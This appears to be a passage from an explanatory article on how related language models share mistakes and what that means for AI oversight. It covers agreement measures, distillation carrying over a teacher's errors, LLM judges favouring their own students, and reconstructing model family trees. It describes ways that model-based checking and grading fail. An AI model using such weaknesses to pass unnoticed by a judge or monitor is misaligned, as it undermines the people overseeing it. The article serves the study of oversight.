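*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called CAPA that uses all the questions. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, the measure used for the copies of Pythia models. Its chance level is how often two independent models would give the same answer if they had the same accuracies as the models being compared. In the example, the models agree on 60 + 12 questions, or 0.72 of the total. Independent models would agree on 0.7 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.3 · 1/3 = 0.52. CAPA is therefore (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than chance.

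An older measure, error consistency, depends only on whether each model is right or wrong. It is 0.52 here. If the models never chose the same wrong option, it would still be 0.52, but CAPA would fall to 0.17. CAPA can also use the probabilities a model assigns to each option, so it doesn't treat a 51–49 preference as a firm choice. This means two identical models score below 1 if they are unsure of their answers.

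The baseline of one in three assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive. If both models, when wrong, chose option A 60 percent of the time and each of two other options 20 percent of the time, they would match by chance 44 percent of the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) corrects for such habits by shuffling each model's wrong answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model were both wrong on 15 science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10, or 67 percent, compared with 31 percent after shuffling. The sample is tiny, and shuffling does not correct for individual questions that have a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key.

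### Family or accuracy?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) is the largest study of whether related models make the same mistakes. It uses answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's for open models and Stanford's HELM. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, so the chance level is lower there. The last three rows of the table show how much each factor adds to agreement when both models are wrong, with the other factors held fixed.

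| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Agreement by chance | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Average agreement | 0.423 | 0.600 |
| Same developer | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | Not measured |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.050 | +0.136 |

A shared origin matters more than accuracy on Hugging Face, but less than accuracy on HELM. One likely reason is that the Hugging Face list includes many models that individuals made by fine-tuning a developer's model, so some pairs share weights as well as a design. Models of similar size also agreed more often. Together, the factors explain 34 percent of the variation in agreement between pairs on Hugging Face and 61 percent on HELM.

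Some pairs of models made unusually similar mistakes. When Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97 percent of the time, as we would expect if Meta built one on the other. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, did so 99.9 percent of the time, though Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them. A hidden connection or an error in the data is more likely than coincidence.

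The effect of accuracy supports a rival explanation, that strong models make similar mistakes whatever their ancestry. As models improve, their remaining errors are increasingly on questions with a tempting wrong answer. Most developers also train on much the same public text. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. Part of that correlation comes from the events themselves, since all forecasters get surprising outcomes wrong.

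*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found an exception to the family pattern. The errors of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model were more similar to those of a Gemma model than to those of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which covered 17 models that handle images and text, did find a family effect. The correlation between two models' question-by-question results averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them.

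### Why a different family helps so little

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured what the family effect is worth to someone who uses one model to check another. They studied 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. For each model they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal values and labels a claim true or false. The outcome of interest was false agreement, in which the probes of both models accept the same false claim. Its rate depends on how often each probe errs, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and on the correlation between their errors, $\rho$:

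$$\mathrm{FA}=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With one kind of probe, the correlation averaged 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. If each probe accepts 20 percent of false claims, two siblings' probes will both accept a false claim 0.04 + 0.36 · 0.16 = 9.8 percent of the time, compared with 0.04 + 0.26 · 0.16 = 8.2 percent for unrelated models. Using a sibling with a 10 percent error rate as the checker lowers the figure to 6.3 percent, so in this example halving the checker's error rate helps more than switching to an unrelated model.

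The measured rates were 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. With a second kind of probe, they were 8.4 and 8.9 percent, so the unrelated pairs did slightly worse. This is partly because two families had only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average. The correlation was still lower across families after Gorbett and colleagues left those two out, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared only models of similar size. That comparison had few pairs, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

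### Mistakes that come from a teacher

Models in the same family can make the same mistakes because of their data, their weights or their teacher, and comparisons between families do not separate these causes. To isolate the teacher's effect, researchers have to train the same student with and without a teacher. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (Agarwal, Khare and Kumar, 2026) reports this comparison in particle physics, for models that classify whether a spray of particles from a collision came from a top quark.

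In one study, each of six teachers was distilled into each of five small students. In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's false alarms than the same student trained without a teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a background event, a student was more likely to accept the event if its own teacher had, so the shared mistakes were not just due to hard cases. Even so, distillation removed many more mistakes than it added.

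After learning from the same teacher, two students with different designs also made almost the same predictions on average at every level of teacher confidence. If language models behave the same way, a common teacher would make siblings more alike even though neither learns from the other. But a student can be too small for this to happen, since one with about a thousand parameters came no closer to its teacher with distillation than without it.

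*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in language model pretraining. It counts a prediction as correct if the true next token is among a model's ten most likely. Distillation improved the student's perplexity by 30 to 40 percent on the 2 to 5 percent of tokens that only the teacher predicted correctly, but made it 55 to 65 percent worse on the 2 to 4 percent that only an undistilled baseline model predicted correctly.

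The choice of loss can determine whether a student learns its teacher's rare mistakes. *ErrOPD* (2026) trained a teacher to make a particular error in about 2 percent of its answers, then used it for on-policy distillation. The student made the error in about 1.5 percent of its answers with forward KL, and in none of 6,400 answers with reverse KL. Reverse KL gives little weight to tokens that the student itself rarely writes, so a student that never starts to make the error gets almost no training signal towards it.

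No published study appears to have compared the mistakes of distilled siblings with those of independently trained ones in a family of language models. Godey and Artzi found that nested siblings agreed on the next token more often than separate ones did, but their measure included agreement on correct predictions as well as on mistakes.

### Judges that favour their own students

Developers often use one model to judge another's answers. Without an answer key, the judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it made the same mistake itself. Suppose the judge is right on 70 of 100 questions and a weaker model on 50. Both are right on 45 and both are wrong on 25. If they give the same wrong answer on 15 of those 25, the judge marks 60 of the weaker model's answers as correct, ten more than it got right. If they gave the same wrong answer on only a third of the 25, the judge would mark about 53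 as correct. Kim and colleagues found on both leaderboards that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated stronger ones.

The bias also affects questions with no single right answer. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and the three large models then judged the students against each other. Let $W_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that student $i$ wins when model $j$ is the judge, and $A_i$ the average of student $i$'s results under the two judges. The preference leakage score is

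$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

For instance, if each student wins 60 percent of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 40 percent with the other judge, its average is 50 percent and the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20 percent.

The researchers then varied the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation | Writer and judge | Score |
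|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash do both | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | A student of the judge writes the data | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | A student of the judge writes the data | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judge | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judge | 2.8% |

In the inheritance rows, the judge taught one Mistral model, which taught a second, and the judge favoured the second almost as much as it favoured a direct student. The features the judge liked therefore survived two steps of distillation, although only the first step was to a smaller model. The bias was much weaker when the judge was related to the writer but had not taught it, directly or indirectly. The older judges in the last row are also less capable, so they may be worse at noticing the relevant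 features.

All these rows use GPT-4o and Gemini, the pair with the strongest effect among the Mistral students. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was about zero, so preference leakage is common but not universal.

The judges could not tell which answers came from their own students, but a small classifier trained to do so identified the right student 82.4 percent of the time. Style seems to cause much of the bias. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. The bias was strongest for the smallest student in each of three model series, possibly because small models pick up a teacher's style more readily than its substance. A developer who uses a large model to grade its small students could therefore overrate the smallest one the most.

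### Rebuilding family trees from outputs

Ancestry leaves enough of a mark on a model's outputs for researchers to reconstruct some of it. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method from genetics. They gave 111 open and 45 closed models the same short pieces of text and compared how each model continued them. If $P_1(t\mid c)$ is the share of the first model's continuations of text $c$ that begin with $t$, the similarity is

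$$S=\frac{\sum_{c,t}P_1(t\mid c)\,P_2(t\mid c)}{\sqrt{\sum_{c,t}P_1(t\mid c)^2\;\sum_{c,t}P_2(t\mid c)^2}}$$

and the distance between the models is −log S. If one model continues the kettle sentence with *tea* 60 percent of the time and *coffee* 40 percent, and another does the reverse, S is 0.48/0.52 = 0.92 and the distance is 0.08. With 128 texts and 32 samples of each, the method rebuilt the known tree of five models descended from Mistral 7B.

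It also grouped most of the other models by family, but Pythia, Meta's OPT and one Falcon model were hard to separate. All three had trained on versions of the same web collection. Similar outputs, like shared mistakes, can therefore come from common data as well as from descent.

Even one-word answers carry some information about a model's family. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for things like a random number or a favourite colour, in four languages. Assigning each model to the family of the model with the most similar answers was right 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.4 percent by chance.

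A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which model came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) infers the direction from the order of training. If a parent trained on medical text and its child then trained on legal text, both predict the medical text better than their common ancestor does, but only the child has improved on the legal text. The method found the right parent for 74 percent of models, compared with about 17 percent by chance in most of the trees. It requires knowing which training tasks were involved, and the trees contained only fine-tuned versions of one base model, not siblings of different sizes.

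Finding a teacher is harder, because a student may give high probability to any text that is easy to predict. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the student with an earlier version of itself and measures how much better the student predicts each candidate teacher's text. In controlled tests with four candidates, this method identified the teacher of all 19 students. The student's probabilities alone identified the teacher for 29 percent of the students taught by Llama and for none of the others. The method also picked DeepSeek R1 as the most likely teacher of QwQ-32B, which wrote training solutions for the Qwen3 flagships. If that is right, the Qwen3 family descends partly from another company's model.

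### Testing one sibling to learn about another

Suppose a developer tests one sibling on a false claim and the model correctly rejects it. With the 20 percent error rate used above and a correlation of 0.36, the chance that the other sibling accepts the claim falls from 20 to about 13 percent. If the first model came from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, the chance would fall to about 15 percent. On these figures, a sibling's success is only slightly more informative than the success of a model from another family. A sibling's failure is more informative than its success, since it raises the other sibling's chance of failing to about 49 percent.

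These numbers concern factual claims, and unwanted behaviour may follow a different pattern. Gemini 3 Flash shared two faults with its larger sibling, but at different rates. By testing the larger model, the developer could have learned to look for these faults in Flash, but not how common they would be.

Choosing a judge from another company to grade a model removes only part of the problem. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge against known answers, separately for each model it grades. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on comparisons that people had already judged. Changing the judge's instructions did not reduce the judge's bias towards its students, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples cut their measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.
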